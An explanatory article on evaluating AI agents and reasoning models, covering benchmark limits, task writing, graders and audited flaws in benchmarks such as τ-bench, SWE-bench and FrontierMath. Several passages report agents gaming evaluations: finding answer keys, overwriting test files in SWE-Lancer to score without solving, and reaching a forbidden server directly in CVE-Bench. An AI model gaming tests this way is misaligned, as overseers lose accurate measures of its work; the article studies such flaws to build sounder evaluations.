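# Evaluating Reasoning Models and AI Agents: Why Static Benchmarks Fall Short and How Teams Build Their Own Tests and Safeguards

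## What static benchmarks assume and what agents and reasoning models change

Evaluating an AI system means giving it an input, observing what it does and scoring that behavior according to a rule. For years, evaluators usually tested language models with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed correct answers. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Researchers use these benchmarks to rank models, and developers use them to check that a new version has not become worse.

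Static benchmarks are poorly suited to reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens (fragments of words), before it answers. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database query or a payment function and reacting to their results until it stops. Many agents run on reasoning models. A benchmark score is some evidence of whether an agent can handle customers' money, but weaker evidence than it appears to be.

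### One question and one refund

A static benchmark question might describe a shop that refunds any item returned within 30 days of delivery, then ask whether a customer who received a parcel on 3 March and returned it on 9 April is due a refund. Option A is yes, option B is no because the period ended on 2 April, and options C and D offer a partial refund and store credit. The answer key lists B, and a short program gives the model one point if it chose B and none otherwise.

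Often the program takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as the next token, so the model does not have to write an answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes this method as efficient, deterministic and easy to reproduce, but says it can favour models that suit the format of the questions over models that reason well about the task.

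The developers of an invented online shop have built an agent to handle refund requests under the same return policy, and they test it on 40 tasks (all figures about the shop are illustrative). A task is one test case, with a starting state, an instruction and criteria for success. In one task, the starting state is a copy of the shop's database in which a customer paid $48 for a kettle that arrived 12 days ago. The instruction is her message saying that the kettle leaks and she wants her money back. The criteria require exactly one refund of $48 on that order and no change to any other order. The 40 tasks form a suite, which is a set of tasks that measures a stated ability or behaviour.

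The agent has to look up the order, read the policy, check the customer's identity, call the payment tool and write a reply, rather than choose from four options. One attempt at this is a trial, which needs two pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The agent harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop, and it will also be used with real customers. The evaluation harness is the test software that sets up the copy of the database, then starts, records and scores the trials. If the customer has to answer questions along the way, the evaluation harness may also run a second language model to play the customer.

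When the agent stops, the team has a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The reasoning trace consists of the parts where the model works towards its answer or next action. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial, whatever the agent claims about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, while the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. In the kettle example, the agent could similarly overlook an error from the payment tool and tell the customer that her money is on its way.

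Whether anyone notices depends on the grader, which is the code, model or person that scores a trial. A grader that reads only the last message will pass this trial, while one that queries the table of refunds will fail it. Anthropic sketches a similar refund task with several graders. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model judge, which is a language model used as a grader, then assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the actual policy. The example is meant to show the range of graders, and Anthropic expects real suites to use fewer, but even a reduced version checks far more than a multiple-choice benchmark, which only compares the model's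 letter with the correct one.

The validity of the resulting score depends on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can pass the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. If all 40 customers deserved a refund, an agent could pass by refunding everyone without reading the policy, so the suite would lack task validity as a test of policy-reading. The grader that relies on the closing message lacks outcome validity. Multiple-choice items have outcome validity almost automatically once the answer key is correct, but their task validity is weaker because a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time.

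### Six assumptions

The static form rests on assumptions that seldom need stating, because for a question with one short answer they are roughly true.

One assumption of static benchmarks is that the answer is the whole behaviour. This is true of the item about the parcel, because the model produced only the letter. But the refund agent can open three other customers' orders or skip the identity check and still leave the correct final entry in the refunds table.

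Static benchmarks also assume that a fixed answer key can define what counts as correct. A task with many steps has more acceptable routes, and sometimes more acceptable outcomes, than the key's author foresaw. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem from the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, its model Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the user, but failed under the written criteria. An airline might well agree with the criteria, and the key provides no way to decide whether the solution should count as correct.

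Static benchmarks also assume that one run is enough. Reading off the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters gives the same result each time, but an agent that words its second query differently may then follow another path. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of a set of hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but the problems it solved were partly different (the two runs also used different software). A single correct output shows that a system can succeed but not how often, so El Filali and Bedar overstate slightly when they write that it proves nothing.

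Evaluators of static items can mostly ignore the runtime (the software and machines that run the model) because the software does little more than pass text back and forth. An agent's harness determines what the model remembers and which tools it has, and hardware and time limits can also change results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's interactive puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another.

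When every answer on a test is a single letter, the amount of computation behind it hardly matters. A reasoning model can use far more computation on one problem than on the next, and raising the limit can turn a failure into a success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open mathematical problems with a limit of $300 per problem. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought the total to 5, and every recorded solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300.

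Last, a model taking a multiple-choice test can only choose an answer. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, pointed out in November 2025 that agents that can execute code or reach the internet have many new ways to find solutions the evaluator did not intend, and some have found the answer key. Evaluators therefore have to design tasks that prevent such shortcuts, which is rarely necessary for printed questions.

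### How errors compound, and when they do not

Anthropic also warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. A standard piece of arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a refund takes 20 steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps do not influence one another, and that a single mistake ruins the trial. The chance of success is then *p* multiplied by itself 20 times:

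- at 99% per step, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so 82% of trials succeed;
- at 95% per step, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so 36% of trials succeed.

Four points of accuracy per step, which might look like a modest gap on a leaderboard, become 46 points over the whole trial.

The arithmetic is right, but its premises rarely hold. Mistakes are not independent. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right, averaged over many 20-step trials, and still assume that one mistake ruins a trial. If all its mistakes fall in the 5% of trials where it misread the customer's first message and then got every step wrong, the other 95% of trials succeed. If every trial instead contains exactly one mistake, the average per step is still 95%, but no trial succeeds. The 36% from the formula is one value in a range from 0% to 95%, and the per-step figure alone cannot show where in that range an agent lies.

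A mistake also doesn't always ruin the trial, because an agent sees the results of its calls and can react to them. If it enters a wrong order number, the database returns an error and the agent can look the number up again. If the agent repairs four out of five mistakes in time, the share of all steps that stay wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and under the formula's other assumptions the success rate rises from 36% to 82%. But some mistakes can't be undone once the agent notices them, such as sending a payment of $480 instead of $48.

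The formula is still a useful warning that a high score on single steps guarantees little about long tasks. But its predictions can be much too high or too low, so the shop's developers have to run whole trials, from the customer's message to the final state of the database. They should also look closely at the few steps that nobody can undo.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the life of a fixed test

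Even a static benchmark that suits its subject eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the top that it no longer separates them or shows further progress. Mathematics is a good example because the answers are definite and the people who wrote the problems tried hard to make them stay difficult.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. It began in November 2024 with three tiers, on which leading models scored below 2%. On 11 July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. The contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a program could check. Epoch suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. The best score at release was about 5%, according to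 *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Five days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would correspond to three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private.

The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, or 15 of the 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

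By then the test itself needed correcting. Epoch had already found problems with two Tier 4 items in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* traces one of them to the grader, so Epoch could rescore the old solutions. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while running its own tests. Epoch commissioned an audit in which two language models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports the result, published on 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of which are public.

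On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra's score would correspond to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, so every problem has now been solved by some model in at least one attempt, although no single score here reaches 100%. 量子位 reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

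The 5% and 97.6% scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Of the original 50 problems, 19 were corrected or removed. If the answer keys for all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may come from better problems and answer keys, but the published scores do not show how much. Scores still rose steeply within each version.

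Another reason for care is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private items in the original Tier 4. Epoch found no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI did not have, a difference that was not statistically significant. That comparison does not cover Astra.

There is also some doubt about what a correct answer on Tier 4 measured. Models solved the first three problems by relying on assumptions that were true but that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same credit for a derivation as for a well-chosen shortcut. If the benchmark is meant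 to test research mathematics, this is a gap in task validity, and correcting every answer key would not have closed it.

Epoch's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, closes that gap by requiring a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify each step. Its 68 problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, were open when the test appeared. Only Astra solved any in the benchmark run, with 2 solutions, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none. So some mathematics remained beyond the models even after Tier 4 was saturated. However, the low scores reflect the difficulty of formalising a proof as well as finding one, because a model may find an argument and still run out of budget while writing it in Lean. In one earlier case, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

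El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the software benchmark SWE-bench, that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch, and that one on which they already score 80% is too easy to be useful. Epoch's Tier 4 met that standard and still lasted little more than a year. Starting with hard problems makes a benchmark last longer, but anyone who depends on a fixed set of tasks should expect to replace even the hard ones.

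### What static tests still do well

Static benchmarks are still useful. A multiple-choice set costs little to run, gives every model the same questions, and produces the same result when repeated if the scoring is deterministic. El Filali and Bedar point out that benchmarks can also catch regressions, for which the absolute score hardly matters. If a model drops 20 points on MMLU after its developers refresh the training data, something has probably broken, even if MMLU is a poor measure of knowledge.

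Comparability is the hardest of these virtues to replace. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's recent successes in mathematics but not its failures. Outsiders cannot tell how many problems a system attempted, what the attempts cost, or how much human experts steered it. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems, one published harness, one budget and a result for every problem removes those uncertainties, though it cannot by itself rule out that a solution was already in the training data. Most of these controls also work for agents, because every system can be given the same tasks under the same conditions even when the tasks take hours.

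For the shop, a few dozen static questions about the return policy would be a sensible first check whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. They take minutes to run, and a model that cannot count 30 days from 3 March is not ready for a longer trial. A model that passes these questions may still pay the wrong customer, because in the real task the delivery date is in a database, the customer says the parcel came later, and the agent has to decide which date to accept before it sends the money.

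## Collecting and writing the tasks

Before writing tasks, the team should settle which decision the results will inform. The shop's developers may want to know whether a cheaper model would do the job as well, or whether yesterday's change to the instructions broke something. To compare two models, they need tasks hard enough for one of them to fail, but to check for breakage they need tasks that the agent already passes, so that any failure stands out.

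Anthropic recommends keeping capability and regression suites separate. A capability suite holds hard tasks and should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the agent passes most of the hard tasks, developers can move those tasks into the regression suite and keep running them to catch any decline. In a single mixed suite, a gain on the hard tasks could offset a new failure on the easy ones and leave the average unchanged.

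The shop also has to decide whether the agent may pay customers without a person's approval. Developers choose the tasks in both suites for their difficulty, so neither pass rate estimates how often the agent will be right with real customers. For this decision, the shop needs a mix of tasks that resembles the requests it receives. The team can add tasks for rare and expensive mistakes, as long as it reports their results separately.

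### Looking for a public benchmark

Someone may already have written suitable tasks. The closest match for the shop is probably τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a retailer or an airline, and the agent has to follow a written policy. But the policy, tools and database are not the shop's.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) makes the same comparison for coding agents. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report and a copy of a popular open-source project. It leaves out a company's private code libraries, its conventions, the instruction files that steer its agent and the other tools that take up the model's attention. Microsoft recommends using public scores to rule out clearly incapable models and notice when a new version is worse, then choosing between the remaining models by testing them on one's own tasks.

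A public score is evidence about other work to the extent that the work is similar to what the benchmark tested. The same article goes too far in claiming that a score carries no information about a use the benchmark did not test, and this contradicts its own remark that a model scoring 30% on SWE-bench is probably not ready for production. The shop would have good reason to avoid a model with a very low score on τ-bench's retail tasks, but little reason to switch between two strong models because of a five-point gap.

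### Gathering the first tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with whatever the developers already check by hand before each release. If the agent is already in use, the team can add tasks from the bug tracker and support queue, beginning with the failures that hurt users most. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. It had seen teams put off testing because they thought they needed hundreds. A small suite can work early on because changes to the agent tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs more tasks and harder ones, because the remaining improvements are small.

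Microsoft recommends even fewer tasks, five to ten scenarios that cover developers' most common work. It advises against tasks that every model passes or every model fails, since they don't help in choosing a model. That advice would be wrong for a regression suite, which should consist of tasks the agent always passes. Neither company reports an experiment behind its number, so both numbers are best read as rules of thumb.

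A complaint needs some editing before it can be used as a task. Suppose a customer wrote that she had returned two mugs and the agent refunded only one. A developer copies the order into the test database, replaces her name and address, leaves her message unchanged, and specifies what the refunds table should contain when the agent finishes. Anthropic found that this worked best when a dedicated team was responsible for the testing software and people who knew the subject contributed most of the tasks. At the shop, those people would be the staff who handle refunds today.

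Complaints give a biased sample of failures, though. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. For a refund agent, complaints will also reveal plenty of wrongful refusals but few wrongful payments, because customers who receive money they weren't owed probably won't report it. The team has to look for wrongful payments in its accounts or make up examples.

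It also helps to start early. While the product is still being planned, the team can turn each requirement fairly directly into a test. If they wait, they have to infer from the running system what its makers meant by success.

### Writing tasks that two experts would judge alike

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, judging separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. They should also be able to pass the task themselves.

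Suppose a parcel comes back to the shop on day 31 because the courier lost it for a week. One employee would refund the customer and another would refuse, and both could cite the policy. The shop has to decide what its policy is before the task can test whether the agent follows it, because rewording the task won't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic sees having to make such decisions as a benefit of writing tests early, since two engineers can interpret the same specification differently in unusual cases.

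A question can look clear and still be ambiguous. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain questions into database queries. The task asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. A grader that compares the result with a single stored answer will reject one of these queries.

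The agent must be able to learn from the task everything the grader will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had tasks that told agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that this penalised models that followed the instruction and rewarded models that ignored it.

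The customer's message can still be imprecise. Real customers forget their order numbers and contradict themselves, and the shop needs an agent that can cope with that. The message in the kettle task can be as vague as the original, as long as the agent can find out what it needs and two refund clerks would agree on the right result.

### Proving that an agent can pass

A reference solution is a worked answer that passes every grader. For the kettle task, it could be a short script that checks the customer's identity, finds the order, pays $48 and sends a reply. The team runs the script through the evaluation harness as though it were the agent. If the script fails, the team learns that the task or the grader is faulty before blaming a model.

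Without a reference solution, it is hard to tell whether a task that no model passes is broken or just difficult. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, such as 100, the task is usually broken. That is a sensible assumption for office work such as processing refunds, but not for tasks as hard as the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

A valid task is one that a capable agent can pass and an incapable one can't. A reference solution establishes only the first. To test the second, the team can run agents that have no ability at all, such as one that stops immediately or one that sends every customer the same reply. Any task that such an agent passes should be reviewed. Running these agents takes minutes, yet few benchmark builders publish the results. Of ten well-known agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, six came with reference solutions or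 something equivalent, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a score for a trivial agent, in its case an ordinary search engine.

### Including customers who should not get a refund

A test suite made only of cases where the agent should act will push developers towards an agent that always acts. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude.ai. Its team wrote some queries that the model should search for, such as the weather, and others that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the instructions and the tests many times to find the right balance.

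The shop's 40 illustrative tasks have a similar balance, with 24 customers who are due a refund and 16 who are not. At the end of each trial, the first version of the grader compares the refunds table with its expected contents. For the 16 refusals, the table should not change.

An agent that refuses everyone without reading anything fails all 24 refund tasks and passes all 16 refusal tasks, so it scores 16 out of 40, or 40%. An agent that crashes on start-up gets the same score.

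Reporting the two groups separately would expose both of these agents, since 0 out of 24 next to 16 out of 16 is hard to miss. But separate scores do not help with a less extreme and more likely case, in which an ordinary agent searches for an order, fails to find it and gives up. The agent leaves the table untouched, so on a refusal task the grader counts this as a correct decision.

The team therefore adds a check to the refusal tasks. To pass, the agent must look up the order and tell the customer the reason that applies to her case. The agent that refuses every request without reading it now fails all 16 refusal tasks, and its total score falls from 40% to 0%. The reasons for refusal should also vary. If every refusal concerned a late return, an agent could open each order, ignore its contents, and recite the 30-day rule. Some customers should instead ask about an item they never sent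 back or an order that the shop has already refunded.

Matched pairs make the suite even harder to pass by luck. The team can copy the kettle task and change only the delivery date, from 12 days ago to 45, leaving the customer's message as it was. An agent that ignores the delivery date will handle both tasks the same way and get one wrong.

### The same flaw in published benchmarks

An agent similar to the one that refuses everyone has passed some tasks in τ-bench, a published benchmark. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable airline ticket, and the agent is supposed to check the booking and say no. Success on those tasks meant leaving the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024,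 scored 35% on the airline tasks. Repeated trials would not have caught the problem, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time.

This finding comes from a wider study in which Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI developers had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025. They used these benchmarks, published reports of flaws and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the tasks, the grading and the reporting of results. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to measure how much the flaws mattered. Seven of the ten had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

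| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Doing nothing passes tasks that call for a refusal | A do-nothing agent gets 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks |
| τ-bench | Some tasks only require the reply to contain a certain text | An agent that outputs all the data gets 40% and 9.6% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
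| WebArena (using websites) | Graders ignore irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), Chrome tasks | Live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The WebArena judge also accepted a wrong travel time. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer was 63 minutes, but the judge passed a reply whose two parts added up to 53.

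The count of seven in ten needs careful reading because it includes any benchmark that misses a single item on the checklist. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is counted as having a task flaw because its instructions do not state which versions of Python and PyTorch the agent will use. SWE-Lancer is counted because an agent could replace the tests with a line that always passes. Only Cybench, a set of security exercises, met every item on both tasks and grading. The measured effects in the table, which range from a few points to the whole scale, better show how much a score can mislead.

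The two counts also make the line between a bad task and a bad grader look clearer than it is. Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they give τ-bench full marks for its tasks and record the fault under grading. The designers could change the task so that a proper refusal is recorded in the database, or they could have the grader read the reply.

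### What has been repaired

Zhu and colleagues carried out the most thorough repair themselves, on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one attack it covers, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess is true and learns the answer from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

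The researchers found the other fault because agents were doing too well. In another attack, the agent must trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents repeatedly passed this task in trial runs because the server was on the same network and they could reach it directly. After the researchers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%. A task that agents always pass is as suspect as one they never pass, particularly if it was meant to be hard.

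The website for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench, and another for the 13 broken OSWorld tasks. The software vendor Future AGI reports that the original τ-bench repository now carries a notice that its tasks are out of date, with a pointer to the successor for corrected ones. Scores published before the repairs are still in circulation, so a τ-bench score means little unless the benchmark version is known.

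The study documents flaws in KernelBench, WebArena and SWE-Lancer but no repairs, and it cautions that later versions may give different results. The version and the audit also matter for SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accept some wrong patches. Before running a real agent on any of these benchmarks, a team can run a do-nothing agent on the current release, though that would catch only some of the flaws in the table.

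### From a company's request to a finished task

The checklist helps with tasks that already exist, but collecting tasks from the people who need the work done is a separate problem. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *AlphaEval*. They built 94 tasks with seven companies, in fields from recruitment to clinical trials.

Their survey of 27 companies that make AI products suggests why such help is useful. Of these, 63% had little confidence that a new model version improved their product. About 70% relied on developers to test as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria. The 26% represents only seven companies, so it is a rough indication of how common the problem is.

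The process has four stages:

1. **Finding partners.** The researchers looked for companies with real work for an agent to do, experts who could help to define success, and a willingness to share anonymised data.
2. **Working out the requirement.** This took about a month per company, with at least one meeting a week. One partner in clinical data first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured file format. The meetings showed that the job involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to the fields of a form and checking the constraints.
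3. **Packaging the task.** Each task became a folder with the instruction, some settings, the input files and a grading script, in a format that was the same for every company.
4. **Trying it out.** The researchers ran leading agents on the tasks and went over the results with the company, usually through three or four rounds of corrections.

The correct answers often had not been written down. For a recruitment task in which the agent picks 6 of 24 applicants to interview, the researchers used the company's actual shortlist.

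Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models, released in late 2025 and early 2026, and four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100. Many tasks give partial credit, so this score is not the percentage of tasks it completed. Results varied greatly between fields. The highest score in procurement was 88.09, while the highest in recruitment was 38.91.

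AlphaEval departs from Anthropic's advice by deliberately keeping the vagueness of the original requests in its tasks. Lu and colleagues argue that spelling everything out removes what makes real work difficult. They have a point, since a clerk who needs every unwritten rule explained isn't much help. But the vagueness also makes low scores harder to interpret. A second recruiter might well have picked a different six applicants, so some of the shortfall in recruitment may reflect disagreement between people. On a research task, the grading script checked for three particular papers. The best agent's survey showed a real understanding of the field but lost credit because it cited related papers instead.

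Experts do not always agree, even with written criteria. Two experts who separately judged 1,000 individual points from AlphaEval's results gave the same verdict on 84.7% of them. For the shop, the sensible compromise is to use vague customer messages but only count cases with a clear verdict. If two refund clerks still disagree about a case after discussing it, the shop should leave it out of the pass rate.

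AlphaEval also supports including tasks where the right answer is that the request can't be met. Some of its procurement problems had no solution because the requirements conflicted. Most agent responses still gave a purchase plan, dropping a requirement without mentioning it, and a buyer might have placed the order. The shop's suite should contain at least one request like this, for example from a customer who wants her refund on a card that the payment system no longer accepts.

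### Why tasks that last hours are scarce

Most of these steps take more work as the task gets longer. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and only 5 of them would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Writing a reference solution for one of those 5 takes an expert at least two working days. A second expert then has to check that the verdict is fair, and longer tasks usually have more acceptable results to allow for. If someone finds a mistake in the instruction, part of this work has to be redone.

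Lu and colleagues estimate that professionals would need 2,420 hours to do all 94 tasks in AlphaEval, or about 26 hours per task, at a cost of $154,000 to $231,000. The 11 software tasks alone account for 946 of those hours. A language model made the first estimates and experts then corrected them. The model's figure for the software tasks was 2,458 hours. The researchers saved some effort by using work that companies already needed and, in some cases, had already done.

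Running a long task can be quick by comparison. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 14 minutes per AlphaEval task. Most of the expense is the experts' time, so faster models do little to relieve the shortage.

Results on so few long tasks are unreliable. With five tasks, one faulty task can move the pass rate by 20 points. Long tasks also tend to depend on more files, services and websites, any of which may change, as they did in OSWorld.

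A team can test only part of a job. For the clinical company, Lu and colleagues considered having the agent either build the complete set of trial forms or only calculate the permitted dates for each visit, which involved most of the difficult reasoning. The shorter task takes less work to write and grade, but it cannot show whether an early mistake would have spoiled the later steps.

Most of the shop's refunds take a clerk a few minutes. The longest cases are disputes that stretch over two weeks of emails, but nearly all of that time is waiting, so the team can keep the whole exchange in one task and move the test database's clock forward between messages.

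## Grading the results with code, model judges and people

Anthropic recommends scoring a trial with code where possible, using a model judge where the task needs more flexibility, and having people occasionally check both.

Code works well for checks with a definite answer, such as comparing text, running a program's tests, querying a table or counting the turns in a conversation. It is fast and cheap, gives the same verdict every time, and usually lets a developer trace a wrong verdict to a particular line. But it accepts only the answers its developer anticipated. A grader that looks for the text "$48.00" will fail a correct reply containing "48 dollars".

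A model judge reads the transcript or the finished work and applies written criteria, known as a rubric. It can accept many wordings of the same answer and assess qualities such as clarity. It costs more than code and may grade the same transcript differently on different days. Teams can't tell how accurate it is until people have graded some of the same trials.

Experts can notice problems that no one thought to put in the criteria, and their judgement is usually the standard for the other graders. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another more often than a team might expect. It makes sense to use them to settle what counts as a pass, check the other graders, and grade work whose quality is a matter of professional judgement.

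### One refund and three graders

In an illustrative trial of the kettle task, the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order, reads the policy and refunds $48. It then apologizes for the leak and tells the customer the money will arrive tomorrow, but under the shop's policy refunds take up to five working days.

The code grader queries the database and the log of tool calls. It finds exactly one refund of $48 on the right order, no change to any other order, and a successful identity check before the refund, so the trial passes.

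The model judge receives the transcript, the policy and three questions: whether the reply explained what the agent had done, whether every statement about refunds matched the policy, and whether the reply acknowledged the customer's trouble. The judge answers yes to the first and third questions. It answers no to the second and quotes the promise of money by tomorrow, so the trial fails.

A refund clerk agrees about the date but is more concerned that the agent didn't report the leaking electric kettle. The shop's staff report leaking electrical goods as a possible safety fault, and the agent had a tool for doing this. Neither of the other graders could have caught this, because the team had never written the rule down. Once the team adds the rule to the agent's instructions, code can check the database for a fault report, so the clerk no longer has to.

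Anthropic suggests giving a model judge an option such as "Unknown", so that it doesn't make up a verdict when the transcript lacks the evidence. It also suggests grading each quality in a separate call to the judge. If one call grades everything, a reply's warmth and good writing might raise its grade for accuracy.

The team still has to combine the results. It can require every check to pass, add up weighted scores and set a threshold, or make some checks compulsory and weight the rest. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. With partial credit, developers can see progress that doesn't change the pass rate.

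Partial credit can also hide a serious error. An agent that passes four of five checks scores 80%, even if the one it failed was whether it paid the right person. The shop should therefore require the agent to pass every check on money and identity, and give partial credit only for the reply. When deciding whether to let the agent pay customers, the shop should count only complete passes.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

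Software seems the easiest work to grade because a computer can run it, but a correct fix may fail tests that a developer wrote to check a different one. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and the code changes that resolved them. Its grader runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with tests that should pass both before and after. The agent never sees either set.

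OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

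In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The original code change for one task fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% of tasks had various other flaws.

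These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The engineers found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 they did not audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited those tasks too.

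An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex, its coding agent, explored each project's files, ran tests and studied how models had failed. The agents made several independent passes, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

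The reviewers sorted the flaws into four main kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details that the prompt does not specify, so correct solutions fail.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
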